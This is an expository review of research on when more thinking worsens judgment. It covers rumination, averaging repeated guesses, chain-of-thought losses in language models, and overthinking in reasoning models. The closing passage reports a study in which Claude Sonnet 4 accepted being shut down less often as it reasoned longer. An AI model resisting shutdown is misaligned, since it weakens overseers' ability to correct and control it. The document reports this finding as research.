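The students in the third experiment then read about awkward social situations, such as friends who seem to be avoiding you. Each story had a beginning and a happy ending, and the students filled in the steps between. Judges rated how effective those steps would be. The dysphoric students who had ruminated produced less effective solutions than the other three groups. Dysphoric students who had pictured clouds did about as well as students in a normal mood, and rumination did not detectably worsen the solutions of students in a normal mood.

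The harm therefore depended on low mood and rumination together. In the other two experiments, the same combination made students interpret imaginary events more negatively and expect fewer good things in their own future. This suggests how extra time can worsen judgment even in someone able to solve the problem. If a low mood brings mostly discouraging thoughts to mind, eight minutes of self-examination brings up more of them, and the person then uses them to judge the problem. Similarly, when people gave reasons for liking a poster, the thoughts that came to mind were a biased sample.

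The style of thinking matters as well as low mood. In *Distinct modes of ruminative self-focus*, Watkins and Moulds (2005) asked depressed patients and people who had never been depressed to think about themselves and their feelings in one of two ways. In the abstract version, people considered the causes, meanings and consequences of what they felt, while in the concrete version they focused on the experience itself. They then did the same kind of story-completion task. The depressed patients produced better solutions after the concrete version than after the abstract one, but the version made no clear difference for people who had never been depressed.

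Patients in both groups thought about the same topic for the same length of time, so neither time nor topic can explain the gap. Watkins has argued that abstract questions such as "Why does this always happen to me?" lead people to general conclusions about themselves, whereas solving a problem requires details, such as what was said and what they could do next. The result fits that account, though the experiment tested only a brief exercise and imaginary problems.

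Andrews and Thomson (2009), in *The bright side of being blue*, proposed that rumination can be useful and that depression evolved to help people analyse complicated problems, particularly social ones. In their view, low mood keeps a person's attention on the problem, while loss of pleasure and withdrawal from company remove distractions, so the person can break the problem into parts and work through them slowly. This may take weeks and feel terrible, but it would be worth it if it led to a good solution to a problem such as a failing marriage.

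They also argued that the laboratory results reflect limited attention. A person who is busy with a serious problem at home will do badly on an experimenter's task, and distraction raises the score by freeing up attention. On this view, the score doesn't measure how well the person was analysing the problem at home. This is a fair objection to the 1995 experiment, in which the students solved imaginary problems after thinking about themselves. It is harder to apply to Watkins and Moulds, whose patients all focused on themselves and still solved problems better after one style of thinking than after the other.

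Some evidence suggests that depressed people can be careful decision-makers. In *Performance Benefits of Depression*, von Helversen and colleagues (2011) had people pick the best option from a series that appeared one at a time, with no chance to go back. Acutely depressed people chose better than healthy people because they held out for better options. This supports the idea that low mood can make people more thorough, but the experiment did not measure rumination, and continuing to look at new options is almost the opposite of going over old ones.

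Critics reply that the hypothesis needs evidence that rumination solves people's problems, and there isn't much. Kennair and colleagues (2017), in *Depression: Is Rumination Really Adaptive?*, argue that depressed people's rumination is mostly unproductive and that treatments aimed at reducing it relieve depression, which would be odd if rumination helped. Several studies that followed people over time have also found that those who ruminate more tend to become more depressed later, even allowing for how depressed they were at the start. These studies have the same weakness as the chess records, because worse problems could cause both the rumination and the later depression. The experiments avoid this weakness by assigning rumination at random, but they last minutes, and Andrews and Thomson were writing about rumination that lasts weeks.

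Part of the disagreement may come from using "rumination" for two different habits. In *Rumination Reconsidered*, Treynor, Gonzalez and Nolen-Hoeksema (2003) divided a standard rumination questionnaire into brooding, such as asking "Why can't I handle things better?", and reflection, such as writing down one's thoughts and analysing them. People who brooded more were more depressed both at the time and later, while people who reflected more were more depressed at the time but less depressed later. Measurements from the first interview alone would have made reflection look harmful.

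## Guessing twice: the second estimate is worse, the average is better

Someone who gives two numerical answers to the same question can average them instead of choosing one. In *Measuring the Crowd Within*, Edward Vul and Harold Pashler (2008) asked 428 people eight factual questions, such as what percentage of the world's airports are in the United States. They then unexpectedly asked everyone for a second, different answer to each question, 255 of them immediately and the other 173 three weeks later.

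The second guesses were less accurate than the first, but the average of the two was more accurate than either. For people who guessed again immediately, averaging reduced the squared error of the first guess by 2.5% to 10.4% (95% confidence interval). For those who waited three weeks, the reduction was 11.6% to 20.4%.

Asking another person helps much more than guessing again yourself. Vul and Pashler calculated how many different people's guesses would have to be averaged to match the average of two guesses from one person. It took 1.11 people when the second guess came immediately and 1.32 when it came three weeks later, so a second guess of your own is worth 0.11 or 0.32 of someone else's. These fractions come from a curve of how error falls as more people's guesses are averaged.

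### Why the average can beat both guesses

Suppose the right answer is 100 and someone first guesses 110. *The Wisdom of Many in One Mind* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2009) shows that any second guess between 70 and 110 will bring the average closer to the truth than the first guess was. A second guess of 75 is off by 25, but the average of 92.5 is off by only 7.5. A second guess of 115 is closer to the truth than 75, but the average of 112.5 is worse than the first guess, because the second guess is too high like the first and further off.

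The same reasoning works over many questions. Let *M*₁ and *M*₂ be the mean squared errors of the first and second guesses, and let *C* be the average product of the two errors. The error of the average is half the sum of the two errors, so squaring it gives

mean squared error of the average = (*M*₁ + *M*₂ + 2*C*)/4.

If the guesses are unbiased, meaning their errors average to zero, then *M*₁ and *M*₂ are the variances of the errors and *C* is their covariance. With variances of 100 and 121 and a covariance of 60, the average has a variance of (100 + 121 + 2 × 60)/4 = 85.25. The second guess is 21% worse than the first, but the average of the two is about 15% better than the first.

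The average beats the first guess whenever *M*₂ + 2*C* is less than 3*M*₁. In the example, this holds as long as the covariance is below 89.5. If the two errors are unrelated, *C* is zero, and averaging helps as long as the second guess has less than three times the mean squared error of the first. The average also beats any second guess that is worse than the first.

Averaging can't remove an error that both guesses share. Suppose that all the guesses in the example are also 20 too high. This adds 20² = 400 to *M*₁, *M*₂ and *C*, so the mean squared error is now 500 for the first guess and 485.25 for the average. Averaging still reduces the error by 14.75, but that is now only 3% of the first guess's error. Adding more guesses doesn't remove the shared error either. If *n* guesses each have variance *V*, covariance *C* with one another and a shared bias *b*, their average has a mean squared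 error of *b*² + (*V* + (*n* − 1)*C*)/*n*. As *n* grows, this falls towards *b*² + *C* but never below it.

### Replications and the value of waiting

Steegen, Dewitte and colleagues (2014), in *Measuring the crowd within again*, repeated the experiment with Belgian students after publishing their study plan. They used the same eight questions, translated into Dutch. The table gives mean squared errors for both studies. The last column is calculated from the others using the formula above.

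| Study and timing of second guess | People | First guess | Second guess | Average | *C* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original, at once | 255 | 555 | 638 | 508 | 420 |
| Original, three weeks later | 173 | 542 | 610 | 447 | 318 |
| Replication, at once | 471 | 589 | 615 | 541 | 480 |
| Replication, three weeks later | 140 | 517 | 589 | 467 | 381 |

The average was the most accurate estimate every time. Steegen and colleagues also list two smaller replications in which people made their second guess immediately. Averaging reduced the error of the first guess by 3.6% in one and 2.4% in the other, and the smaller reduction was not statistically significant. So the benefit of averaging seems to be real, but it is small when the second guess comes soon after the first.

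The benefit of waiting is less certain. In the replication, averaging the two guesses gave a squared error 48 lower than that of the first guess when students guessed again at once, and 50 lower when they waited three weeks. Waiting made the errors less alike, as the lower value of *C* shows, but it also made the second guesses worse relative to the first, which cancelled much of the advantage. The replication also recruited the two groups separately, so they may have differed in other ways.

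In a much larger dataset, averaging did help more when people waited between estimates. For three years, a Dutch casino chain offered €100,000 for the best estimate of how many pearls, diamonds or chips were in a giant champagne glass. Van Dolder and van den Assem (2018) analysed nearly 1.2 million entries in *The Wisdom of the Inner Crowd in Three Large Natural Experiments*. When people submitted two estimates at the same moment, the errors had a correlation above 0.8, and the average's squared error was 16–18% lower than the mean of the two estimates' squared errors. When more than five weeks separated the estimates, the reduction was about 30%. However, the players chose when to enter, so those who waited may have differed from those who did not.

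In this competition the second estimates were better than the first. In 2013, for example, mean squared error (on a logarithmic scale) was 3.12 for first estimates, 2.73 for second estimates and 2.47 for the average. People could talk to one another between visits or think of a better way to count, so a second guess is often worse than the first, but not always.

Averaging many guesses from one person improved accuracy little more than averaging one guess from each of two people. Van Dolder and van den Assem divide each error into a bias everyone shares, a personal bias, and noise that varies between guesses. Averaging one person's guesses reduces only the noise, while averaging across people also reduces the personal biases. If personal biases have variance *τ*² and noise has variance *σ*², unlimited guesses from one person leave *τ*², and one guess from each of *T* people leaves (*τ*² +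 *σ*²)/*T*. Setting these equal gives *T* = 1 + *σ*²/*τ*². After the researchers removed the effect of learning between guesses, personal bias had about twice the variance of noise, so unlimited guesses from one person were worth about one and a half people.

Neither kind of averaging removes the bias that everyone shares. In 2015, the average of all 407,622 estimates, taken on the logarithmic scale, was 86% too high.

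One person's repeated guesses can be as useful as a crowd's if each guess is independent of the others. *Harnessing the wisdom of the inner crowd* (Herzog and Hertwig, 2014) describes an experiment from the 1930s in which J. R. Stroop had people rank a set of weights by heaviness, in some cases up to 50 times. The weights looked identical, so people couldn't remember their earlier rankings. Averaging one person's rankings improved accuracy as much as averaging rankings from different people.

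### How people arrive at a second guess

Averaging two estimates helps less when they have similar errors, so it might help to make people think differently the second time. Herzog and Hertwig had 101 students estimate the dates of 40 historical events twice. They told half the students to assume that their first estimate was wrong, think of reasons why, consider whether it was too high or too low, and then make a new estimate. Averaging the two estimates improved accuracy by 4.1% for these students and 0.3% for those who just guessed again. Averaging a student's first estimate with another student's would have improved accuracy by 7.1%.

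The advantage of the instruction depends on how accuracy is measured. White and Antonakis reanalysed the data in *Quantifying Accuracy Improvement in Sets of Pooled Judgments* and found that students without the instruction gave the same answer twice 20% of the time, compared with less than 1% for the others. The original analysis took each student's median gain over the 40 dates, and repeated answers pulled that median towards zero. When White and Antonakis compared each student's median error before and after averaging, both groups improved by 5.1 years, from an error of about 131 years. In *The crowd within and the benefits of dialectical bootstrapping*, Herzog and Hertwig (2013) agreed with them that averaging helps and that the instruction's advantage depends on the measure, but replied that the purpose of the instruction was to get people to change their answers.

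One step in that instruction can backfire. *The Psychology of Second Guesses* (Gaertig and Simmons, 2021) reports nine studies with 8,465 people. In most of them, people estimated what percentage of survey respondents would give a certain answer, such as preferring politics to sports. Before the second guess, half the participants had to say whether the true figure was higher or lower than their first guess.

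The researchers describe two ways of producing a second guess. In resampling, a person makes a fresh guess the same way as before. If the person's guesses scatter around the truth and the first one happened to be high, the next will probably be lower, so the average will usually improve. The other way is to adjust the first guess up or down. Someone who doesn't know which direction is right will choose the wrong one half the time, and will sometimes adjust too far even in the right direction. In an example where a person's guesses scatter around the right answer, the average beats the first guess 64% of the time with resampling and 44% of the time with adjustment in a random direction.

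In the first five studies, the question about direction made averaging less useful:

| What people estimated | Average beat first guess: without / with the question | Second guess more extreme: without / with the question |
|---|---|---|
| Survey answers, online | 51.1% / 46.5% | 41% / 49% |
| Survey answers, in a laboratory | 55.2% / 49.1% | 29% / 40% |
| Survey answers, with two kinds of bonus | 51.4% / 49.6% | 39% / 46% |
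| Survey answers, no bonus | 47.3% / 45.6% | 45% / 50% |
| Basketball results | 54.8% / 50.4% | 30% / 44% |

"More extreme" means further from the middle of the scale, which was 50% for the surveys and a tied game for basketball. Most of the true answers were near the middle and about three quarters of first guesses were already too extreme, so moving further out usually made them worse. The drop in how often averaging helped was statistically significant in three of the five studies. These percentages measure how often the average was more accurate, not by how much, so a figure below 50% does not prove that averaging increased the total error.

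The sixth study included questions with extreme answers, such as what percentage of respondents own a television (95%). People's first guesses on these tend to be too moderate. Asking about direction raised the share of cases in which the average beat the first guess from 53.1% to 57.9% for these questions, but lowered it from 50.9% to 47.9% for questions with moderate answers. The benefit of reconsidering therefore depended on whether it happened to shift guesses in the direction opposite to the original error.

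People may also choose a direction without being asked to. Among participants who never saw the question, first guesses were significantly more accurate than second guesses in five of the nine studies and significantly less accurate in one, the basketball study. Pure resampling would make the two guesses equally accurate.

### The last answer and the average as training targets

In Vul and Pashler's experiment, some people made a second guess immediately after the first. Their second guesses had a mean squared error 15% higher than their first guesses, but the average of the two had an error 8.5% lower than the first. A model trained to give the second guess would therefore have become less accurate, while one trained to give the average would have become more accurate.

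According to Herzog and Hertwig's review, people choose the more accurate of their own estimates more often than not, but in the studies so far they would have done better by always averaging. However, they also report that averaging had mixed results for quantities with no obvious upper bound, and no benefit in the only study of confidence judgments.

The gain may also be hard to repeat. Fiechter and Kornell (2021), in *How the wisdom of crowds, and of the crowd within, are affected by expertise*, showed people boxes of 50 to 100 asterisks for two seconds and asked how many there were. Averaging one person's estimates improved accuracy. Another group first completed 12 practice trials with feedback, and their squared error was about one-fifth as large. For this group, averaging across people still helped, but averaging one person's estimates no longer did. Each person gave nearly the same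 answer every time, and most of the remaining error was bias.

Training a model on its own averages should use up the benefit in a similar way. If the training works perfectly, the model gives its old average at once and its repeated answers agree. A second round then has almost no noise left to remove, and the bias is still there. (Training on majority votes raises a related problem.)

### Asking one model the same question many times

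Much of a language model's error can be bias from the start. For *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models in Fermi Estimation*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) collected 2.51 million answers from 15 models to 529 Fermi questions, which ask for rough estimates of quantities that are hard to look up. They measured errors in orders of magnitude, so an answer ten times too high has an error of 1.

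Averaging thirty answers from the same model reduced its error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at best. If the answers had been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74–79%. It was smaller because a model tended to make the same mistake every time it saw a given question. These repeated mistakes accounted for a median of 90.6% of the variance in its errors (*ρ* = 0.906). Thirty such answers are equivalent to only 1.10 independent ones, by the formula *N*/(1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*).

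Making the answers more varied hardly helped. When Fortuna and Bertalanič made four of the models choose their words more randomly, the spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a ten-answer average changed by at most about 1%. Letting models revise their own answers twice reduced the error by 0.029 orders of magnitude, when a typical error was about two. In another test, five copies of a model read one another's answers and revised their own. Their disagreement fell by 93%, but their accuracy barely improved, so a developer who took agreement as a sign of correctness would have been misled.

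These were fairly small models with extended reasoning switched off, and larger ones may behave differently. Brenne and Meske (2026), in *Wisdom Of The (AI) Crowd*, asked three leading models of 2025 for eight estimates, thirty times each, and let them reason as they liked. The error of an average can never exceed the average error of the guesses in it, so it's the size of the improvement that matters here. It varied enormously:

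| Model and question | Average error of single answers | Error of the thirty-answer average |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, blood donations per day | 17.2% | 1.1% |
| GPT-5, blood donations per day | 20.1% | 9.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, cost of rebuilding New York's subway | 420.6% | 403.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, a retailer's share price | 22.6% | 22.6% |

Averaging had no effect on Claude's error because all thirty estimates were on the same side of the true price, a clear case of shared bias. Gemini's estimates of blood donations fell on both sides of the truth, so their errors largely cancelled. Eight questions are too few to show which pattern is more common.

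*Probing LLM World Models* (2025) offers some evidence that weaker models benefit more from combining answers. According to Fortuna and Bertalanič's summary, taking the median of thirty answers to questions about how many objects were in a container produced large gains for weak models and none for the strongest. On the same 15 questions, Fortuna and Bertalanič found that averaging reduced one model's error by 21.7%, but the median reduction was 2.1%.

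Consulting a different model is the nearest equivalent to asking another person. When Fortuna and Bertalanič combined five different models of similar accuracy, the error was 6.6% lower than the average error from combining copies of just one of them. But different models also tended to make the same mistakes, and none of the 4,928 mixtures was significantly better than five copies of the most accurate model.

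## Tasks where step-by-step thinking hurts people, tried on models

The experiments on people may help predict where extra reasoning will hurt a language model. In *Mind Your Step (by Step)* (2024; published at ICML 2025), Liu, Geng and colleagues tested models with and without a chain of thought on six tasks where thinking in words makes people do worse.

The researchers expected a chain of thought to do harm if thinking makes people worse at the task and models share the limitation that causes this. For example, words are a poor way to record the exact shape of a face, and a model that writes out its reasoning also relies on words. But someone comparing four apartments may forget most of the facts about them, while a model can look back at every fact. Three of the six tasks seemed to meet both conditions.

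### Artificial grammars

In artificial grammar experiments, people study strings of letters such as FDXDC and DGUMQR, then judge whether new strings follow the same hidden rules. The rules form a finite-state grammar, a network of points joined by arrows labelled with letters. Any route from start to finish spells a valid string. People can learn to recognise valid strings without being able to say how. In 1993, Fallshore and Schooler found that people who had to put their thinking into words did worse. Some other experiments, though not all, found that people also did worse when told to look for rules.

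Liu and colleagues generated 100 grammars and 4,400 questions. Each question listed 15 valid strings and a new string, and the model had to judge whether the new one was valid. Half the new strings were valid, and the rest had one wrong letter. The model answered yes or no, either straight away or after reasoning.

| Model | Correct when answering directly | Correct with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
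| GPT-4o | 87.5% | 64.4% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 70.7% | 62.7% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 68.0% | 62.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 65.9% | 57.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 65.9% | 67.7% |

Guessing would score 50%. Three other Llama models lost about two points each. GPT-4o lost enough accuracy that reasoning must have turned at least 26% of its correct direct answers into wrong ones, even if it corrected none of its wrong ones.

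One of GPT-4o's mistakes shows how this can happen. Asked about the string DGBDQC, it wrote that all the examples had seven letters and rejected the string for having six. But nine of the fifteen examples had five or six letters. The string was valid, and the examples gave decent evidence of this, since they contain every pair of neighbouring letters in it. A model answering directly can use many weak clues of this kind at once, but GPT-4o relied on one simple, false rule in its written reasoning.

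Step-by-step reasoning still lowered GPT-4o's accuracy in most variations of the experiment. The loss was 12 percentage points with five-point grammars and 17 with four-point ones. It disappeared only with three-point grammars, where GPT-4o got everything right with or without reasoning. Telling GPT-4o to look at pairs of letters raised its accuracy with reasoning only to 68.4%. Having it write five lines of reasoning and vote for the best one also barely helped.

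In the most quoted result, o1-preview, an early reasoning model from OpenAI, scored 57.7% on a sample of 440 questions, 36.3 points below GPT-4o answering directly. Differences in training between the two models could explain some of that gap. GPT-4o's own results are better evidence because they compare a single model with and without reasoning. Its score fell 31.5 points, from 94.0% to 62.5%, when it reasoned about what appears to be the same sample.

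### Describing a face

In 1990, Jonathan Schooler and Tonya Engstler-Schooler ran the best-known experiment on whether describing a face makes it harder to recognize. People watched a video of a bank robbery, and some then spent five minutes describing the robber's face. Only 38% of them later picked him out of eight photographs, compared with 64% of people who had done something else. Psychologists call this effect verbal overshadowing.

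Later experiments mostly found a smaller effect, and many were too small to measure it well. For *Registered Replication Report* (Alogna, Attaya, Aucoin and colleagues, 2014), 31 laboratories therefore repeated the experiment using a shared plan registered in advance. Describing the robber lowered correct identifications by 4.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 0.9 to 7.2).

However, the shared plan put the tasks in the wrong order. People wrote their descriptions straight after the video and then did a crossword for 20 minutes, whereas in the main 1990 experiment they did the filler task first and wrote the description just before the line-up. When 22 of the laboratories repeated the study in the original order, the loss was 16.3 points (12.1 to 20.5), and all 22 found a loss. Verbal overshadowing is therefore far better established than the jam effect, though its size depends heavily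 on timing.

It's less clear that describing a face damages the memory of it. When people who had written descriptions made a mistake, they were more likely than the others to say the robber was not in the line-up, and less likely to pick the wrong man. The robber was in every line-up, so greater caution alone would have lowered their scores. *Remembering Social Events* reports that most research points to a change in how people look at faces, since describing one makes them focus on details and they carry that focus into the line-up. This would also explain why *Verbal overshadowing of face memory does occur in children too!* (Dehon, Vanootighem and Brédart, 2013) found no link between how accurately people described a face and how well they identified it.

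Liu and colleagues gave models an easier task than the witnesses had. The model saw a computer-generated face and had to find the same person among five other pictures, with the first picture still available. All the faces in a question matched the same description of age, hair, eye colour and so on. When the models reasoned first, accuracy fell in all six, although one drop was too small to distinguish from chance. GPT-4o went from 64.0% to 51.2%, Claude 3 Opus from 44.0% to 29.6%, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, by far the best at the task, from 97.8% to 94.8%.

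In the closest human comparison, an experiment in *Let's talk about faces*, people described faces to each other and then did slightly worse at matching photographs seen side by side. The drop may have come from tiredness rather than from describing the faces.

Another of Liu and colleagues' results doesn't fit their explanation very well. If reasoning hurts face recognition because words can't capture the differences between similar faces, it should hurt less when the faces differ in ways that are easy to describe. But when they tested GPT-4o on 100 questions with such faces, reasoning lowered its accuracy from 61% to 32%, a bigger loss than with similar faces. They rightly treat this as confirmation that reasoning hurts face recognition, but it also suggests that something besides the limits of language contributed to the loss.

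### Learning labels that have exceptions

Asking people to explain what they observe helps them discover broad patterns. In 2013, Williams, Lombrozo and Rehder showed that it can also hinder learning when a pattern has exceptions. Their participants learned to sort vehicles into two groups, and those who had to explain why each vehicle belonged in its group learned more slowly and made more errors. They kept looking for a general rule, although the pattern did not fit every vehicle.

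In Liu and colleagues' version, a model saw ten vehicles one at a time, labelled each as A or B and then received the correct label. It repeated the list up to 15 times, stopping once it got all ten right. One feature, such as whether the vehicle drives on glaciers or in jungles, predicted the label about 80% of the time. Each vehicle also had a unique number plate, so from the second pass onwards the model could look up the plate's correct label earlier in the conversation.

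| Model | Average passes when answering directly | Average passes with a chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 2.3 | 6.4 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 2.4 | 5.5 |

GPT-4o needed 331% more passes with a chain of thought, and the true figure would be higher because many of its runs reached the limit of 15 passes without succeeding. Its accuracy stayed at about 80%, which is the score from applying the general rule and ignoring the exceptions.

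When Liu and colleagues told GPT-4o to concentrate on the number plate and check whether it had seen that plate before, it got every vehicle right on the second pass, with or without reasoning. So a chain of thought can handle this task, but GPT-4o's reasoning used the wrong method by default. Instructions helped less in the grammar task, where advice about letter pairs recovered only a small part of the loss.

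The rule is also useful for vehicles the model has never seen, because it is right four times out of five and an unfamiliar number plate is no help. On the first pass, when every vehicle was new, GPT-4o did better with a chain of thought.

### Three tasks where the human result did not carry over

The other three tasks gave mixed results. The table shows the percentage of correct answers, first when the models answered directly and then when they used a chain of thought.

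| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3 Opus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting a contradiction | 53.2 → 93.9 | 65.2 → 67.5 | 62.7 → 58.8 |
| Tilting cups of water | 38 → 40 | 42 → 38 | 42 → 38 |
| Choosing an apartment, best one slightly ahead | 47 → 45 | 50 → 62 | 35 → 50 |
| Choosing an apartment, best one well ahead | 80 → 87 | 81 → 95 | 72 → 84 |

The contradiction task pairs a statement such as "if A, then always B" with "A, but not B". People who first explain how both could be true become worse at noticing that the statements contradict each other. Liu and colleagues point out that the people in the original experiment had no training in logic, while models are trained on a great deal of it. That could explain GPT-4o's large improvement, but not why Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 1.5 Pro got worse. Gemini had the highest accuracy without reasoning, at 73.2%, and fell to 68.2% with it.

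In the cups task, people judge how much water a second cup needs so that the water in both cups reaches the rim at the same angle of tilt. They do better by imagining the movement than by reasoning in words. Models have no experience of tilting cups, so they had no such ability for reasoning to disrupt. None of the differences between their results with and without reasoning was statistically significant, but with only 100 questions the test could easily have missed a modest loss.

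The apartment task comes from Dijksterhuis's work on distraction. Liu and colleagues attribute the models' gains to their ability to reread every fact, which turns the choice into something close to addition. A simpler possible explanation is that deliberation doesn't hurt people on this task either, since in the largest test of choices like this, people who deliberated did no worse than people who were distracted. The task may therefore not meet even the first of the two conditions.

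Liu and colleagues also checked whether human experiments are a better guide to tasks where reasoning hurts models than picking tasks at random. They drew 100,000 random sets of 50 from 378 comparisons in an earlier survey of chain-of-thought research by Sprague and colleagues. None had a larger average loss from reasoning than their own full set of 50 comparisons between direct and reasoned answers. This is good evidence that they found unusually bad cases for reasoning, but weaker evidence that the method will work on a new task, because the 50 comparisons come from only six tasks and models tested on the same task tend to fail together.

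### Newer models and related tasks

The original prompts were also very simple. They told the model to reason before answering or to think step by step, and allowed at most 1,000 tokens (pieces of text) for the reasoning. Models trained to reason at length might do better, but the grammar test included only one, o1-preview. All the models in the study are now old, and nobody seems to have published a repeat of the six tasks on models from 2025 or 2026, so it is unknown whether the losses persist. Several later studies have tested similar tasks, though.

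The closest experiment is a grammar task in Ma and Xu's *Implicit In-Context Learning* (2025). GPT-4o and the reasoning model o3-mini judged 120 strings, with feedback after each. Both learned, and GPT-4o was somewhat more accurate. In another experiment, on an invented language with two kinds of phrase, o3-mini rejected nearly every new sentence, often explaining that it accepted only sentences that matched the examples it had seen. But it was closer than GPT-4o to human adults in how it formed plurals of invented nouns. Ma and Xu set o3-mini to low reasoning effort, and the comparison is again between two different models.

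Jin, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Can Hurt the Inductive Abilities of Large Language Models*, tested whether models could work out hidden rules in games. They showed models a short record of play in which some chess pieces moved normally and others followed odd rules, such as going straight and then one square diagonally. Most models did well on the normal rules. On one of the odd rules, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 were right 55–65% of the time, while the reasoning models they were paired with scored below 25%.

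Factors other than reasoning may explain some of that gap. The version of DeepSeek-R1 tested has 32 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, while DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion. GPT-4o also judged whether each stated rule was correct, including the rules it stated itself.

A stronger test compares the same model with and without step-by-step reasoning. *The Curse of CoT* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 models on nine sets of puzzles that required inferring a pattern from examples and applying it to a new case. Direct answers were right 5.1 percentage points more often on average than answers given after step-by-step reasoning. The researchers then had models recite Shakespeare's sonnets or count down from a number before answering. Accuracy generally fell as this unrelated text got longer, so part of the harm seems to come from putting any long text between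 the examples and the answer. Placing the model's reasoning before the examples recovered some of the loss, but direct answers were still more accurate.

Zheng and colleagues also tried reasoning models on three of the nine sets. DeepSeek-R1, here presumably the full-sized model, averaged 26.8%, and DeepSeek-V3, which shares its base model, averaged 26.5% when answering directly. R1 scored 6.8 points lower than V3 on translating sentences into a formal notation, but 6.5 points higher on visual puzzles written out as symbols and numbers. Training a model to reason at length may therefore remove the average loss while leaving losses on some tasks.

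Models don't always do well on such tasks when they answer directly, either. In *Randomly Sampled Language Reasoning Problems Elucidate Limitations of In-Context Learning* (2025), models had to predict the next symbol in small made-up languages. With or without a chain of thought, they did worse than simple programs that count which symbols tend to follow which. In *Evaluating the Formal Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models through Chomsky Hierarchy* (2026), the reasoning model o3 had the highest accuracy on a range of formal-language problems but solved only 27.8% of them.

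The most recent results come from *SyntaxBench* (2026), which tests operations on individual characters in models whose reasoning can be switched on and off. Given four examples to learn from, Qwen3.6-27B was right 95.2% of the time with reasoning off and 88.6% with it on. Gemma4-31B scored about the same either way on most tasks. So reasoning can still make a 2026 model worse, at least on simple tasks it already does well.

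On tests of logic, by contrast, reasoning clearly helps. *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score* (2026) compared GPT-5 with and without reasoning on 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test. Reasoning corrected 38 answers and spoiled 3, which raised accuracy from 95.5% to 98.8%. Claude Opus 4 corrected 33 and spoiled 7, with almost all of the benefit on logical reasoning and no meaningful gain on reading comprehension. Qwen and GPT-5 started from almost the same accuracy, but reasoning spoiled at least 7% of Qwen's right answers and only 0.3% of GPT-5's, so a high starting score doesn't determine whether reasoning will hurt.

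*Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (Apsel and Jones, 2026) also tested the idea behind the grammar task. Apsel and Jones suggested that if reasoning disrupts statistical patterns a model has learned, it should also weaken stereotypes. They had models match words such as "career" and "family" with men's or women's names, and scored the answers from −1 to 1, where 1 is fully stereotyped. With reasoning on, the average for Claude Opus 4.1 fell from 0.589 to 0.181, but the averages for Gemini 2.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 hardly changed. Reasoning had no similar effect on non-social associations, such as the slightly negative feel of the word "cause", which counts against the idea that it suppresses learned associations in general. The models may instead have recognised the stereotypes and applied their safety training.

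### What distillation would teach

Suppose a developer used distillation to train GPT-4o to give, without reasoning, the answers to the grammar questions that it reaches after reasoning. If the training worked perfectly, the accuracy of its direct answers would fall from 87.5% to 64.4%. Distillation of this kind can work well. *Scaling Competence, Shrinking Reasoning* (2025) reports that, after training on reasoning tasks, models kept their accuracy even when the researchers removed the written reasoning. This is useful when reasoning improves the answers, but when reasoning makes them worse, the same process could make the loss of accuracy permanent. Nobody seems to have tried it on tasks where reasoning does harm, so this remains a prediction.

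The vehicle task would probably be the worst case. GPT-4o's errors were mainly on the vehicles that broke the rule, so more attempts would mostly have repeated those errors. A model trained on them would learn the rule but lose the exceptions, which it had learned in about three passes without reasoning.

A developer can avoid this by comparing direct and reasoned answers on questions with an answer key, separately for each kind of task, before choosing which to train on. That would mean training on reasoned answers for the law school questions and direct answers for the artificial grammars. Where reasoning does worse, the developer could try a different prompt before giving up on it, since one extra instruction was enough to fix the problem on the vehicle task.

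## Reasoning models that think past the right answer

The grammar and face experiments compared answers given with and without a chain of thought. Reasoning models nearly always write one, often thousands of tokens long, so for them the chain's length matters more than whether to write one. *When More Thinking Hurts* gives an example from AIME, an American mathematics contest. After 4,000 tokens on a counting problem, a version of DeepSeek-R1 had the right answer, 220. By 8,000 tokens, its reasoning included doubts about the count, and it had changed the answer to 198.

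Researchers call this overthinking. If it is common, a developer who trains a model on the answers at the end of its longest chains will teach it many answers like 198. Its frequency is hard to measure, and some of the most striking figures are not very reliable.

### Tasks built to make longer reasoning fail

In *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute*, Gema, Hägele and colleagues (2025) looked for tasks on which models become less accurate as they reason for longer, a pattern known as inverse scaling. They tested nine reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3, DeepSeek-R1 and several versions of Claude. In one set of runs, they asked for a certain amount of reasoning. In another, they let the model decide how long to reason, collected five answers to each question and compared those with shorter reasoning to those with longer reasoning.

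They found five ways in which longer reasoning went wrong, the first of which was distraction. A typical question said that you have an apple and an orange, added up to five irrelevant statements about probabilities, and asked how many fruits you have. The answer was always 2. Claude Opus 4 got almost every question right without reasoning, but only about 85–90% with long reasoning, and about 80% when the irrelevant material was Python code. The model often reached the simple answer in its chain of thought and then went back to the irrelevant numbers, apparently trying to use everything in the prompt.

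OpenAI's o3 mostly resisted these distractions but had trouble with questions that looked like famous puzzles. One question gave the probability that two people in a room share a birthday, then asked how many rooms there were. The answer was 1, but the models recognised the birthday paradox and began to solve it. Adding irrelevant statements made o3 more accurate, probably because they made the famous puzzle harder to recognise.

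The third pattern appeared when models predicted students' grades from facts about their lives. Hours of study had the strongest correlation with real grades, at 0.73. As Claude Opus 4 reasoned for longer, its predictions depended less on study and more on sleep and stress. Something similar may have happened to the jam tasters when they gave reasons. The problem largely went away when the prompt included 8 or 16 other students and their grades.

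The fourth was that models lost focus on logic puzzles with many interlocking clues. In the shortest answers, they worked through the clues in order, while in the longest they often tried one hypothesis after another and doubted sound deductions.

The last pattern concerned questions about being shut down, which have no answer key. With more reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4 accepted being turned off in 47% of its answers, down from 60%. The share rose from 72% to 76% for o3 and hardly changed for DeepSeek-R1. Sonnet 4 often added that its preference for continuing might be only simulated. Most of the other 14 sets of safety questions showed no clear trend for any model, so this result is limited to one model and one topic.

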